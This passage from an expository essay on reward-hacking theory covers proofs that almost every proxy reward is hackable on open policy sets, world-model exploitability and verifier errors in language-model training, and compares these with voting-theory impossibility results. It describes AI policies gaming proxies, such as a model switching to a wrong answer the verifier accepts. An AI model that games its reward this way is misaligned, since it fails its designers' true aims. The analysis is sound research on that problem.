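in which everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), the term for the starting state. The agent cannot influence where it starts, so every policy gains or loses the same amount on average. Researchers call this potential shaping, and as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, it preserves the ordering of policies for exactly this reason. A constant reward is the special case in which every state has the same potential.

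*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when they differ only by some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and moving reward between an action's possible next states while keeping the action's average reward the same. The third change has no effect on a reward written as R(s, a), which doesn't depend on the next state.

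These results show how few proxies are unhackable. A reward function consists of |S| × |A| numbers. Shaping accounts for |S| dimensions, one potential per state, which leaves |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions that affect how a reward ranks policies. In this reduced space, every trivial reward maps to the origin, and the rewards equivalent to the true one form the ray from the origin through the true reward. With 10 states and 4 actions, the space has 30 dimensions, and every non-trivial proxy off that ray is hackable.

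In the example with three actions, the space has two dimensions. Subtracting a constant makes the third reward 0, and if the first reward was larger than the third, rescaling makes the first reward 2. The second reward must then be exactly 1, so a proxy with a second reward of 1.1 fails.

In two or more dimensions, a ray has zero volume. A proxy whose errors follow a continuous probability distribution over the whole space, such as independent normal errors in every reward, therefore has zero probability of being safe. With one state and two actions, there is only one dimension, and safe proxies are not rare. If the first action is truly better, any proxy that gives it a higher reward than the second is equivalent to the true reward.

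Designers do not choose rewards at random, and a designer who knew the true reward could simply use it. In practice, though, designers have no margin for error. Skalse and colleagues apply this to rewards for narrow tasks, such as washing dishes. A reward like this will be hackable if it is treated as a proxy for everything people value, and they suggest that a reward function must either encode broad human values or risk being hacked. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions, because their definition is so strict. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that even if we know that two rewards are hackable, we do not know whether the trained policy will do good or harm, let alone cause a catastrophe.

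A current example is a language model trained against a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects its answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) treats acceptance as the proxy reward and correctness as the true one. Suppose the verifier accepts the correct answer and one wrong answer but rejects a second wrong answer. A model that gives the correct answer half the time and the rejected wrong answer the other half has an acceptance rate of 50%. If it switches to always giving the accepted wrong answer, its acceptance rate rises to 100% but it is never correct. If every policy is allowed, this single verifier error makes the proxy hackable.

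A narrower question is whether training itself produces a reversal. In the paper's training process, any fall in correctness comes with a rise in acceptance, so the policies before and after the fall form a hackable pair. A rise in the share of accepted answers that are wrong does not by itself make the pair hackable. Suppose correct answers rise from 40% to 50% of all answers and accepted wrong answers rise from 5% to 20%. Wrong answers then grow from 11% to 29% of the accepted total, but the later policy still scores higher on both rewards.

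### Keeping only good or nearly deterministic policies

A reversal matters less if it involves policies that no sensible training process would produce. Skalse and colleagues therefore consider two smaller policy sets. The first contains only policies whose expected return is within ε of the best possible, since a good learning algorithm should not end up with a low return. The second contains only policies that, in every state, give one action a probability of at least δ, where δ is below 1. This set suits an algorithm that acts almost deterministically and occasionally explores at random.

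Neither restriction helps, however small ε is and however close δ is to 1, because both sets are open. If a deterministic policy with the best possible return is changed to choose an action at random on a small enough fraction of steps, its return falls by less than ε and its favoured action in each state keeps a probability above δ. Any policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from this one's also stays within both limits, so the theorem applies to each set.

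The robot with the proxy [1, 1, 0] gives an example of each. The highest possible proxy return is 2, so both plans in the table's first pair are within 0.1 of the best. In the second pair, the robot does the same thing in each room at least 99% of the time.

| Restriction | Chance of cleaning attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy return of at least 1.9 | 100%, 100%, 0% | 2 | 2 |
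| Proxy return of at least 1.9 | 100%, 90%, 100% | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Same choice in each room at least 99% of the time | 1%, 0%, 0% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Same choice in each room at least 99% of the time | 0%, 0%, 100% | 0 | 1 |

In the first pair, a robot that gains the last 0.1 of proxy return loses 0.9 of true return. In the second, it gains 0.01 and loses 0.99.

The possible loss depends on whether the true reward or the proxy defines the set of nearly best policies. Any two policies within ε of the best true return differ by at most ε in true return, so if the proxy reverses their order, the loss is at most ε. But a designer who could measure true returns would have little need for a proxy. If the proxy defines the set, the loss can be many times larger than ε, as in the table.

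Keeping the agent close to a starting policy doesn't make the proxy unhackable either, because the policies within any fixed distance of the starting policy also form an open set. The theorem stops applying when δ equals 1, because only the finitely many deterministic policies remain. Some unhackable proxies usually exist for a finite set of policies.

### Errors in an agent's model of its environment

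An agent with the right reward can still rank policies wrongly if it misjudges where its actions lead. Many agents plan with a world model, a learned model of their environment that predicts the next state from the current state and action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the definition of hackability to such models. It compares two models of the same environment, the second of which can be the real environment. They are exploitable if, under a fixed reward function, some policy has a higher return than another under the first model but a lower return under the second.

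Suppose a delivery robot can take an icy road, take a dry road or stay at its base. A delivery by the icy road earns 10, but the robot slips and fails 10% of the time, so the icy road earns 9 on average. The dry road is slower and always earns 9.5, and staying at the base earns 0. The robot's model uses a 6% chance of slipping, which gives the icy road a value of 9.4. The model still ranks the three options correctly. But a policy that takes the dry road 97% of the time and otherwise stays at the base earns about 9.2 on average. This is more than the 9 the icy road actually earns but less than the model's 9.4, so the model wrongly ranks this policy below always taking the icy road.

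The 2022 proof does not extend to errors of this kind because it relies on both returns being linear functions of the same visit counts. Here, each policy has one set of visit counts in reality and another in the model. The 2026 paper instead works with the action probabilities, and the return is a ratio of two polynomials in those probabilities. In the earlier example of waiting or leaving, with a reward of 1 for waiting and a discount factor of ½, a policy that waits with probability p has an expected return of p/(1 − p/2).

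The proof compares the gradients of the two returns. The gradient of a return at a policy is the direction in which small changes to the action probabilities increase that return fastest. If the two gradients point in different directions at some policy in the open set, then some small change to that policy raises one return and lowers the other, so the two returns put the original and changed policies in opposite orders.

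The other possibility is that the two gradients point the same way throughout the open set, wherever neither is zero. If an equation between ratios of polynomials holds throughout a small region, it holds wherever they are defined. The gradients must therefore be parallel across all policies that give every action a positive probability. Moving between policies without changing the first return then leaves the second unchanged too. The policies that share a given first return form one connected region, so they all share the same second return. The second return therefore depends only on the first and rises with it, which makes the two equivalent. By continuity, the same holds for policies that never take some actions.

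The resulting theorem states that if the policy set is open, any two non-trivial, non-equivalent returns must rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues' theorem is the special case in which only the rewards differ. The proof no longer needs both returns to be linear in the same visit counts, but it still uses linearity within each model to show that policies with equal returns form a connected region.

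A learned model that predicts accurately may still rank policies incorrectly. On an open policy set, any non-trivial model that is not equivalent to reality is exploitable, even if the comparison includes only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies. The exception is an agent with a discount factor of 0, which values only its immediate reward and does not need predictions, so all models are equivalent for it. The paper also derives a weaker guarantee, which allows small reversals in the ranking, for agents that do not plan too far ahead.

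If a wrong model reverses the true order of two policies, a wrong reward can reverse it too. One such reward gives each action in each state its visit count in the real environment under the policy the model ranks higher, minus its visit count under the other policy. With this reward, the policy the model ranks higher beats the other by the sum of the squared differences between their visit counts, which is positive. The true reward ranks them the other way round, so the two rewards are hackable.

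The converse fails. Suppose one reward function rewards only action A and another rewards only action B. They rank the policy of always taking A and the policy of always taking B in opposite orders. Neither the policies nor the rewards depend on the state, so no mistake about where the actions lead could change either ranking.

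## The case that the theorems state one limit and the case that they state two

Both theorems impose a requirement that looks mild and show that almost nothing meets it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) comes close to treating such results as one limit. It presents reward design as a form of mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with making rules for self-interested people. The agent is the only participant, and the reward function is part of the rules. The paper equates incentive compatibility, which means that a participant gains nothing by misreporting, with "reward hacking failing to pay". It concludes that whatever economists know about the limits of rules also holds for reward functions. If that equivalence holds, the two theorems should have a common source, because strategy-proofness is a strict form of incentive compatibility.

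### A shared pattern

Strategy-proofness amounts to a ban on reversals. Suppose one voter changes her ballot and the winner changes from A to B. If the rule is strategy-proof, her old ballot must rank A above B and her new ballot must rank B above A, by the same reasoning that makes such rules monotonic. The fourth voter's lie in the Borda example breaks this condition, because both of her ballots rank B above A. Unhackability is also a ban on reversals, because a policy change that raises the proxy return must not lower the true return.

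Each theorem rules out solutions over a large set of cases, and the two allow similar exceptions. Some exceptions ignore the orderings, such as a voting rule that always elects the same alternative or a reward that ranks all policies equally. Others copy one ordering exactly, as a dictatorship copies one voter's ranking and an equivalent proxy copies the true reward's. The theorems exclude the first kind by assumption, so only the second kind remains.

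Both theorems are also restrictive only when there are at least three options. With two, as in majority rule between two alternatives or a proxy for an agent with one state and two actions, there is only one comparison to get right.

The pattern does not prove either theorem, though. Ranking people by their age in whole years never reverses their ranking by exact age, however many people we compare. The whole-year ranking is not trivial, and it is not equivalent to the exact one because it can tie people born months apart. A ban on reversals over a large set can therefore allow rankings that neither ignore the original ordering nor copy it. The hacking theorem rules out such intermediate cases because expected return is linear in visit counts, and the voting theorem does so because the rule must name a winner for every set of rankings. Anyone who holds that the theorems state one limit has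 to explain why such different assumptions have the same effect.

### Harsanyi's theorem with one person

The best candidate for a link is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Like the voting theorem, it belongs to social choice theory, but it deals with expected utilities, which behave like expected returns. Suppose each member of a group evaluates lotteries over outcomes by expected utility, and an evaluation for the group as a whole also uses expected utility. Suppose too that if two lotteries are equally good for every member, they are equally good for the group. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

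*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses gifts of fruit to show why the utilities are added together. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In another, the coin decides which of them gets the fruit they like, and the other gets a coconut. Ann and Bob each have an even chance of getting the fruit they like in both lotteries, so the lotteries are equally good for each of them and therefore for the group. If the outcome with two coconuts has a value of 0, then the value of pleasing both must equal the value of pleasing only Ann plus the value of pleasing only Bob.

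Several writers have applied Harsanyi's theorem to AI systems that serve more than one person or goal. The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* uses it to argue that a system acting for many people would maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that the weights must be the same in every state and for every policy.

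*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) presents a result as analogous to Harsanyi's theorem, in a setting closer to reward hacking. A designer has several reward functions and some way of combining them into one ranking of policies. The paper proves that if a single reward function can express this ranking, so can some weighted sum of the original ones. The agent's possible runs correspond to the outcomes in Harsanyi's theorem, and each reward's return corresponds to one person's utility. The result does not follow directly from Harsanyi's theorem, which assumes finitely many outcomes and considers every lottery over them. An agent may have infinitely many possible runs, and its policies produce only some of the lotteries over those runs.

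One of their proofs uses the hacking theorem. Suppose a courier robot must put safety first and use the number of deliveries only to choose between equally safe policies. A single reward that expressed this ranking would never reverse the ranking by safety alone, so by the hacking theorem it would have to be equivalent to the safety reward. But then it would tie equally safe policies instead of ranking them by deliveries. So no single reward can express this priority, as long as the safety and delivery rewards are non-trivial and neither equivalent nor exactly opposed. If the designer uses a reward that counts one accident as heavily as 1,000 deliveries, the robot will accept an extra 0.0001 accidents to make one more delivery.

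Skalse and Abate draw the parallel between Harsanyi's theorem and their own theorem about combined rewards. One can extend the parallel to the hacking theorem by applying Harsanyi's reasoning to a group of one, where the true reward is the only member and the proxy is the group's evaluation. Harsanyi's condition then requires the proxy to rank two policies equally whenever the true reward does.

Unhackability does not obviously require this, because it allows a proxy to rank one policy above another when the true reward ranks them equally. But if the agent can toss a coin between policies, any such difference leads to a reversal. For example, suppose the cleaning robot has the true reward [1, 1, 1] and the proxy [1, 1, 0]. Cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen both have a true return of 1, but the proxy return is 1 for the attic and 0 for the kitchen. The table shows what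 happens when both plans are changed slightly.

| Plan | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic 9 times in 10, otherwise do nothing | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Clean the kitchen 9 times in 10, otherwise clean everything | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The true reward now ranks the kitchen plan higher, while the proxy still ranks the attic plan higher. The same adjustment works for any non-trivial true reward. If two policies are tied under the true reward but not under the proxy, we can mix a small chance of the worst policy into the one the proxy prefers and a small chance of the best policy into the other. The true reward then prefers the second policy, and if the chance is small enough, the proxy still prefers the first. An unhackable proxy must therefore rank two policies equally whenever the true reward does.

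The rest of the argument reuses the coin toss between the best and worst policies from the short proof for agents with a memory. On a scale where the worst policy has a true return of 0 and the best has 1, a policy with a true return of 0.7 ties with a coin toss that gives the best policy a 70% chance. They must also tie under the proxy, so the policy's proxy return lies 70% of the way from the worst policy's to the best policy's. The same holds for every other true return, so the proxy return is a straight-line function of the true return. The proxy is equivalent to the true reward if the line slopes upwards and trivial if it is flat. The line cannot slope downwards, because the proxy would then rank the worst policy above the best.

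This is the hacking theorem's conclusion, and it depends on the lotteries. Without them, the proxy could be any function of the true return that never falls as the return rises, just as age in whole years never falls as exact age rises.

The derivation works wherever the agent can mix policies, so like the short proof, it covers the set of all policies, with or without memory. Smaller open sets can still require the geometric proof. The derivation also requires the agent and the designer to agree on where actions lead. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* notes that Harsanyi's theorem fails if the preferences rest on subjective probabilities. This fits with *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, where a separate proof is needed for an agent that plans with a mistaken model of its environment.

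### What happens when a second person joins

Harsanyi's theorem supports the one-limit view by providing a real connection between reward hacking and social choice. The connection does not extend to the voting theorem, because even in a group of two, Harsanyi's theorem allows a weighted sum that counts both members' preferences, while the voting theorem allows only one member's preferences to count.

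Suppose two flatmates choose a film by rating each option from 0 to 10 and watching the one with the highest total. Their honest ratings are as follows.

| | Film A | Film B | Film C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flatmate | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Second flatmate | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 16 | 0 |

The total meets Harsanyi's condition, because any two lotteries that are equally good for both flatmates have the same expected total. But it is not strategy-proof, because if the first flatmate rates film B at 0 instead of 6, that film's total falls to 10 and her favourite wins. Harsanyi's theorem concerns how to combine preferences that are already known, so it does not limit what people can gain by lying about them.

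With one person, the two requirements coincide, because choosing whatever she rates highest respects her preferences and gives her no reason to lie. The voting theorem therefore rules nothing out in the one-person case, yet this is the case in which Harsanyi's theorem reproduces the hacking theorem.

### One agent is enough for hacking

The simplest objection to the one-limit view is that reward hacking can occur with just one agent and one faulty proxy, whereas the voting theorem is harmless when there is only one voter. That voter is a dictator only in the sense that she gets what she votes for.

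One could reply by counting orderings instead of participants. Hacking always involves two orderings, the true reward's and the proxy's, much as an election with two voters involves two rankings. This makes the numbers match, but strategy-proofness then does not prevent hacking. Suppose a designer submits a reward function and a training process returns the policy that maximises it. This is a voting rule in which the possible policies are the alternatives and the designer is the only voter, and so a dictator. The rule is strategy-proof because she always does best by submitting the reward function that expresses what she wants. But if she cannot write that function down and submits a faulty proxy, the result may still be bad.

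The opposite can also happen, as it does with the flatmates. If they want to maximise their combined enjoyment and both give honest ratings, the total they use to choose a film is equivalent to their true objective. The total is therefore unhackable, but a flatmate can still gain by lying about their ratings.

| Procedure | Can someone gain by misreporting? | Can a higher score mean a worse result? |
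|---|---|---|
| Training maximises one designer's faulty proxy | No | Yes |
| Flatmates choose the highest honest total | Yes | No |

Strategy-proofness and unhackability are different properties, because each problem can occur without the other. This objection to the one-limit view has no good answer. Still, one problem can cause the other. When the first flatmate lies, the total ranks film A above film B, although the two flatmates together would enjoy B more, so the total has become a faulty proxy.

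### Three alternatives are enough for the voting theorem

The voting theorem applies even with two voters and three alternatives, which allow only 36 sets of ballots. Reward hacking, by contrast, can often be avoided when the set of policies is finite, as with the robot's eight all-or-nothing plans.

Suppose an agent has only three policies, which the true reward ranks A, B, C, and the proxy can give them any returns. There are 13 ways to rank three policies if we allow ties. Four of these never reverse the true order. One copies it, one ties all three policies, one ties A and B above C, and one puts A above a tie between B and C. The last two proxies are unhackable without being equivalent or trivial. If the agent can also choose at random among the three policies, both become hackable.

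The extra unhackable proxies on a finite set all depend on ties. If neither reward ties any two policies, a proxy that never reverses the true reward's order must match it exactly, however few policies there are. A deterministic voting rule cannot return a tie, because it must select one winner. This helps to explain why a handful of cases is enough for the voting theorem.

It also helps explain why chance has opposite effects on the two theorems. A voting rule that uses chance can give each of two alternatives some probability, so more rules are strategy-proof. Letting an agent act at random adds policies to compare, and the proxy and the true reward rank some of these in opposite orders where there had been only ties, so fewer proxies are unhackable.

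The one-limit view can therefore accommodate this difference, but the pattern it describes becomes vaguer. The voting theorem needs a rich set of preferences and the hacking theorem needs a rich set of policies, but there is no common measure of richness. With three alternatives, all six rankings are enough for the voting theorem, while the four rankings in the tax example are not. For the hacking theorem, a set of policies that includes an open set is enough.

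### An unwanted dictator and an ideal proxy

It seems odd to say that the two theorems state the same limit, because the solutions they leave are so different. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves only dictatorship, which most people would consider the worst of the familiar voting rules. The theorem on reward proxies leaves only an equivalent proxy, which is the best a designer could hope for.

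The one-limit view is logically compatible with this too. A dictatorship and an equivalent proxy both copy one ordering exactly, and whether that is desirable depends on whether anyone else has a stake in the result. Dictatorship is ideal when there is only one voter, but objectionable when there are several because it ignores everyone except the dictator.

The difference matters more to someone deciding what to do about the theorems. A designer who cannot find an equivalent proxy can still benefit from getting close to one. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves an approximate version of Harsanyi's theorem, in which small violations of his condition lead to a group utility close to a weighted sum. For one person, the coin toss between the best and worst policies gives the same result. If policies with equal true returns never differ by more than 0.01 in proxy return,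 every proxy return lies within 0.01 of a straight-line function of the true return. The robot's proxy [1, 1, 0.99], which can never cause a loss as large as 0.01, meets this condition.

Getting close to a dictatorship has no such benefit. Suppose a dictatorship has four voters and three alternatives, and we change the winner for just one of the 1,296 possible sets of ballots. The new rule is not a dictatorship, so by the voting theorem there is a case where a voter can gain by lying. For the other 1,295 sets, the winner still depends only on the former dictator's ballot. The theorems may share a logical form, but they have opposite implications for how close to come to the solution each one leaves open.

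### Misreported preferences and misstated rewards

A voter who manipulates an election knows her preferences and misreports them. In the setting of the hacking theorem, the agent follows a policy and doesn't report anything. Any gap between the proxy and the true reward comes from the designer, who may have described her aims as honestly as she could.

Gibbard's theorem about game forms may answer this objection because it does not use the notion of honesty. But it still concerns people who do not know what the others will do. It implies that, unless there is a dictator, someone's best action sometimes depends on what the others choose. A lone participant with finitely many actions always has a best action, so every such procedure is straightforward, and a single agent that hacks its reward cannot violate straightforwardness.

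*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* avoids the question of lying in another way, by treating honest behaviour as the behaviour the designer wants. Hacking then gains nothing if the policy with the highest reward is the one the designer wants. This is a much weaker requirement than unhackability. Suppose the cleaning robot has the proxy [1, 1, 0.5], which undervalues the kitchen. Cleaning all three rooms is the best policy under both the proxy and the true reward, so a robot that finds the best policy behaves as intended. But the proxy is still hackable in the same way as [1, 1, 0.99], so a robot that is still learning could switch to a plan with a higher proxy return and a lower true return.

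No impossibility theorem applies if the designer only needs the right policy to be optimal. Skalse and Abate show that for every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some reward function makes it optimal. One such function gives a reward of 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for every other action. They set this definition of a task aside as rather trivial, because training in complex environments often fails to find the best policy, so the reward must also rank the others correctly. A designer who knows which policy she wants can always meet the weaker requirement, but the stricter one is no longer about incentive compatibility.

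Equating hacking with misreporting makes more sense when an agent itself reports something, such as whether it has finished a job. The hacking theorem does not depend on such reports.

Economics has a closer parallel for reward hacking. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved that workers with several tasks shift their effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test results may spend less time on anything outside the test. Economists call this problem moral hazard, and it arises because an employer cannot fully observe or measure what people do. Nobody has to lie about their preferences. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that training an AI system on a learned model of human judgement is a precise instance of this problem. It adds that designers can predict the distortion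 better than most employers because they know how the learned model is built.

The parallel with moral hazard supports the two-limits view, since it places hacking in a different branch of economics from the voting theorem. It does not match the hacking theorem exactly either, because models of moral hazard predict how someone will respond to an incentive, while the hacking theorem compares any two policies in the set, including some that no training process would ever produce.

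Papers that apply the voting theorem to AI training study misreporting by people. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the voters are the raters whose judgements train the system. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), they are people who demonstrate what they want to a shared AI system. Both papers examine whether a person could pull the system towards their own preferences by giving misleading information. The system itself may be doing exactly what the combined information calls for.

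Both theorems involve a ban on reversals, but the ban protects against people who respond to the rule in the voting theorem and against a faulty description of the goal in the hacking theorem. The one-limit view cannot accommodate this difference without giving up what makes the voting theorem distinctive.

### What each theorem holds fixed

The theorems also differ in what they hold fixed and what they allow to vary.

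| | Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem | Hacking theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | A voting rule | A true reward and a proxy |
| Allowed to vary | The voters' true rankings and their ballots | The two policies under comparison |
| Forbidden | A voter gains by misreporting | The proxy return rises while the true return falls |
| What survives | Dictatorships | Equivalent proxies |

As a result, the voting theorem does not determine whether anyone in a particular electorate can gain by lying. If all four voters in the Borda example ranked A first, A would win and nobody would have a reason to lie. The theorem implies only that, when at least three alternatives can win, every rule other than a dictatorship gives some voter a reason to lie under some set of preferences. Organisers who knew the voters' preferences in advance might find a rule that gave those voters no such reason. The hacking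 theorem, by contrast, applies to any particular true reward. Even if the designer knows that reward perfectly, any non-trivial proxy that is not equivalent to it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order.

Economists similarly distinguish single-profile results, which take one set of preferences as given, from multi-profile results, which cover all the sets of preferences a group might have. Harsanyi's original theorem and the hacking theorem are single-profile, while the voting theorem is multi-profile. This difference alone does not refute the one-limit view, because economists have since proved multi-profile versions of Harsanyi's theorem.

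One can extend the hacking theorem in the same way, to a procedure that produces a proxy for every possible true reward. If each proxy must be unhackable with respect to its true reward, it must be either equivalent to that reward or trivial. But this only repeats the original theorem once for each true reward, because the proxy for one reward places no restriction on the proxy for another.

In the voting theorem, a ballot that is a lie for a voter with one ranking is honest for a voter with another, so the winner under one set of ballots restricts who can win under another. The proof follows these restrictions from one set of ballots to the next and shows that a single voter controls the result. The proof of the hacking theorem instead moves between policies and keeps both rewards fixed.

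The two results still fit together in one way, since the hacking theorem describes how easily preferences conflict and the voting theorem how hard it is to settle such conflicts by a vote. If we treat the true reward and the proxy as the preferences of two people, then by the hacking theorem they either rank all lotteries identically or strictly disagree about some pair, unless one of them is indifferent to everything. By the voting theorem, a rule that chooses among three or more possible winners without using chance must either always follow the same voter's preferences or sometimes let a voter gain by lying about theirs.

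## Restricting preferences, options or policies

Both theorems apply to a large set of cases, so an obvious way to avoid their conclusions is to restrict that set. Organisers of a vote may know that voters hold only certain preferences, or they may remove some alternatives from the ballot. A designer may limit what an agent can do. Because the voting theorem assumes a large set of preferences and the hacking theorem a large set of policies, restricting policies may seem analogous to restricting preferences.

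A reward function ranks policies just as a voter ranks candidates. Removing policies leaves the true reward unchanged but gives it fewer policies to rank, so it is more like removing candidates than restricting voters' preferences. The counterpart of restricting preferences is knowing in advance which true rewards are possible.

| Restriction | In a vote | In reward design |
|---|---|---|
| On what people may want | A smaller preference domain | Fewer possible true rewards |
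| On what is available | Fewer alternatives | A smaller policy set |

Corresponding entries in this table can have very different effects. Restricting preferences can avoid the voting theorem's conclusion but does little to avoid the hacking theorem's, while restricting the available options or policies does the reverse.

### The median rule

Some alternatives, such as tax rates or budgets, lie along a line. Preferences over them are single-peaked if each voter has a favourite point, her peak, and prefers the nearer of any two alternatives on the same side of it. She may rank alternatives on opposite sides either way. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits Duncan Black (1948) with first discussing such preferences and with showing that choosing the median peak is strategy-proof.

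Suppose five neighbours must set a budget for a shared garden, and their peaks, in thousands of pounds, are 1, 3, 4, 8 and 9. The median is 4 and the mean is 5. If the budget is the mean of the reported peaks, the neighbour who wants 9 can get it by reporting 29, which raises the total to 45 and the mean to 9. If the budget is the median, the same lie has no effect, because 4 is still the middle report. She can change the median only by reporting less than 4, which lowers it. If she reports 2, for example, the median falls to 3.

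The same reasoning works for every voter, whatever the others report. Let m be the median when she reports her true peak. If her peak is m, she gets her favourite. If her peak is above m, reporting m or anything higher leaves the median at m, and reporting anything lower either leaves it at m or moves it down, further from her peak. If her peak is below m, the same argument applies with the directions reversed. She can never gain by lying, so the rule is strategy-proof.

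The median also beats every other budget in a pairwise majority vote. The neighbours with peaks at 1, 3 and 4 prefer 4 to anything higher, and those with peaks at 4, 8 and 9 prefer it to anything lower.

*Comparing Generalized Median Voter Schemes According to their Manipulability* explains that restricting the domain of possible preferences can make honesty a dominant strategy, because an honest ballot then has to be the best choice in fewer situations.

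### Moulin's fixed ballots

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, determined which other rules are strategy-proof when voters have single-peaked preferences and report only their peaks. He considered rules that are anonymous, meaning that it makes no difference who cast which ballot, and efficient, meaning that no alternative is better than the chosen one for some voters and worse for none. Every such strategy-proof rule takes the median of the voters' peaks and some fixed ballots that are part of the rule. There must be fewer fixed ballots than voters.

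The table applies four such rules to the five neighbours.

| Fixed ballots | Budget | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | Chooses the median peak |
| 0, 0 | 3 | Chooses the second-lowest peak |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | Chooses the lowest peak |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Keeps the budget at 5 unless all five want more or all five want less |

The earlier proof covers all four rules, because a fixed ballot has the same effect as a voter who always reports the same peak. Limiting the number of fixed ballots ensures efficiency. With six fixed ballots of 20, the budget would be 20 even though no neighbour wants to spend more than 9.

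One can also describe these rules by which groups of voters can move the result. In the last row, for example, it takes all five neighbours to raise the budget above 5. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) connects the two descriptions.

Restricting preferences further allows more strategy-proof rules. *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness* (Massó and Moreno de Barreda, 2010) studies voters who always prefer whichever of two alternatives is nearer their peak, even when the two lie on opposite sides of it. Some strategy-proof rules for such voters never choose alternatives in certain parts of the line, which is useful when those alternatives are not feasible.

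Suppose no budget strictly between 3 and 6 is possible, and the rule picks the possible budget nearest to the median peak. The median peak is 4, so the neighbours get 3. With ordinary single-peaked preferences, the neighbour whose peak is 4 might prefer 6 to 3, and she could get 6 by reporting it as her peak. If she always prefers the budget nearer to her peak, she prefers 3 and has no reason to lie. If the organisers can't assume this, they can ask each neighbour for her favourite possible budget and take the median of the answers.

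### Small domains that still force dictatorship

Aswal, Chatterji and Sen (2003), in *Dictatorial domains*, proved that the voting theorem can still hold after a large cut in the number of possible rankings, so the success of the median rule does not extend to every such cut.

Two alternatives are connected if some permitted ranking puts one first and the other second, and another puts them in the opposite order. A domain is linked if the alternatives can be listed so that the second is connected to the first and each later one is connected to at least two before it. With at least three alternatives, every strategy-proof rule that respects unanimity on a linked domain is a dictatorship.

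Linked domains can be small. In a 1999 working-paper version, Aswal and colleagues construct one with only 4M − 6 rankings, where M is the number of alternatives. They connect two alternatives to each other and every other alternative to both, which takes 2M − 3 connections with two rankings each. With 10 alternatives, the domain contains 34 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings. The single-peaked domain on 10 alternatives contains 512 rankings, about 15 times as many, yet it allows the median rule. The effect of a restriction therefore depends on which rankings it removes, and the number removed is a poor guide to that effect.

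A step in the proof for two voters shows which rankings matter. Suppose the first voter ranks A first and B second, the second voter ranks B first and A second, and A wins. While the first voter keeps this ballot, the second cannot get B elected, or she would gain by lying. She cannot get C elected either. If she could, C would have to win when she ranks B first and C second, because C would be the best result she could get. But the first voter prefers B to C and could then get B elected by also ranking it first, since B wins when both voters rank it first. So if the first voter can get A elected over B, she can also get A elected over C.

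This step needs a ranking with B first and C second. Suppose A is the middle tax rate, B the low one and C the high one. No single-peaked ranking puts the low rate first and the high rate second, so the step fails and no single voter has to prevail every time. For example, if two voters use the rule "choose the higher of the two peaks", a voter who wants the middle rate prevails over one who wants the low rate but not over one who wants the high rate.

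For the same reason, single-peaked domains are not linked. Only neighbours on the line can be connected, and a linked domain needs three alternatives that are all connected to one another. Pramanik (2015), in *Further results on dictatorial domains*, proves that dictatorship also follows from a weaker kind of connection than linked domains require.

### Taking options away from voters

Removing alternatives rarely helps, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still applies if at least three remain and voters may rank them in any order. Aswal and colleagues show that removing alternatives can even make the problem worse.

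In some elections, any number of candidates can win and voters' preferences are separable, meaning that whether a voter wants a candidate to win does not depend on who else wins. Suppose a club with an odd number of members holds a separate majority vote on each of two applicants, Kim and Lee. A member's vote on Kim affects only whether Kim is admitted, so a member with separable preferences has no reason to vote dishonestly, and the same is true of the vote on Lee. This procedure is strategy-proof, has four possible outcomes and has no dictator.

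Now suppose the club has to admit at least one of them. Three outcomes remain, and separable preferences allow all six rankings of them.

| Whom the member wants | Possible rankings of the three outcomes |
|---|---|
| Both | Both, Kim, Lee; or Both, Lee, Kim |
| Only Kim | Kim, Both, Lee |
| Only Lee | Lee, Both, Kim |
| Neither | Kim, Lee, Both; or Lee, Kim, Both |

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem now implies that any strategy-proof rule that can produce all three outcomes is a dictatorship. In larger elections, separability still excludes some rankings of the remaining outcomes, so the original theorem no longer applies. Aswal and colleagues use linked domains to show that such constraints typically force dictatorship there too.

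Removing policies cannot make an unhackable proxy hackable. A proxy is hackable if it puts some pair of policies in the wrong order, and a smaller policy set contains no new pairs. Removing an alternative can do more harm to a voting rule, because the rule then has to select a new winner for every set of ballots that used to elect that alternative.

### Knowing which true rewards are possible

In the cleaning example, Skalse and colleagues assume that no room has a negative reward, so cleaning an extra room can never make a plan worse. Even with this assumption and only the eight all-or-nothing plans, no non-trivial proxy is sure to be safe. A proxy that values one room above another is hackable if the other room is truly worth more. A proxy that values all three rooms equally is hackable if one of them is truly worth more than the other two together.

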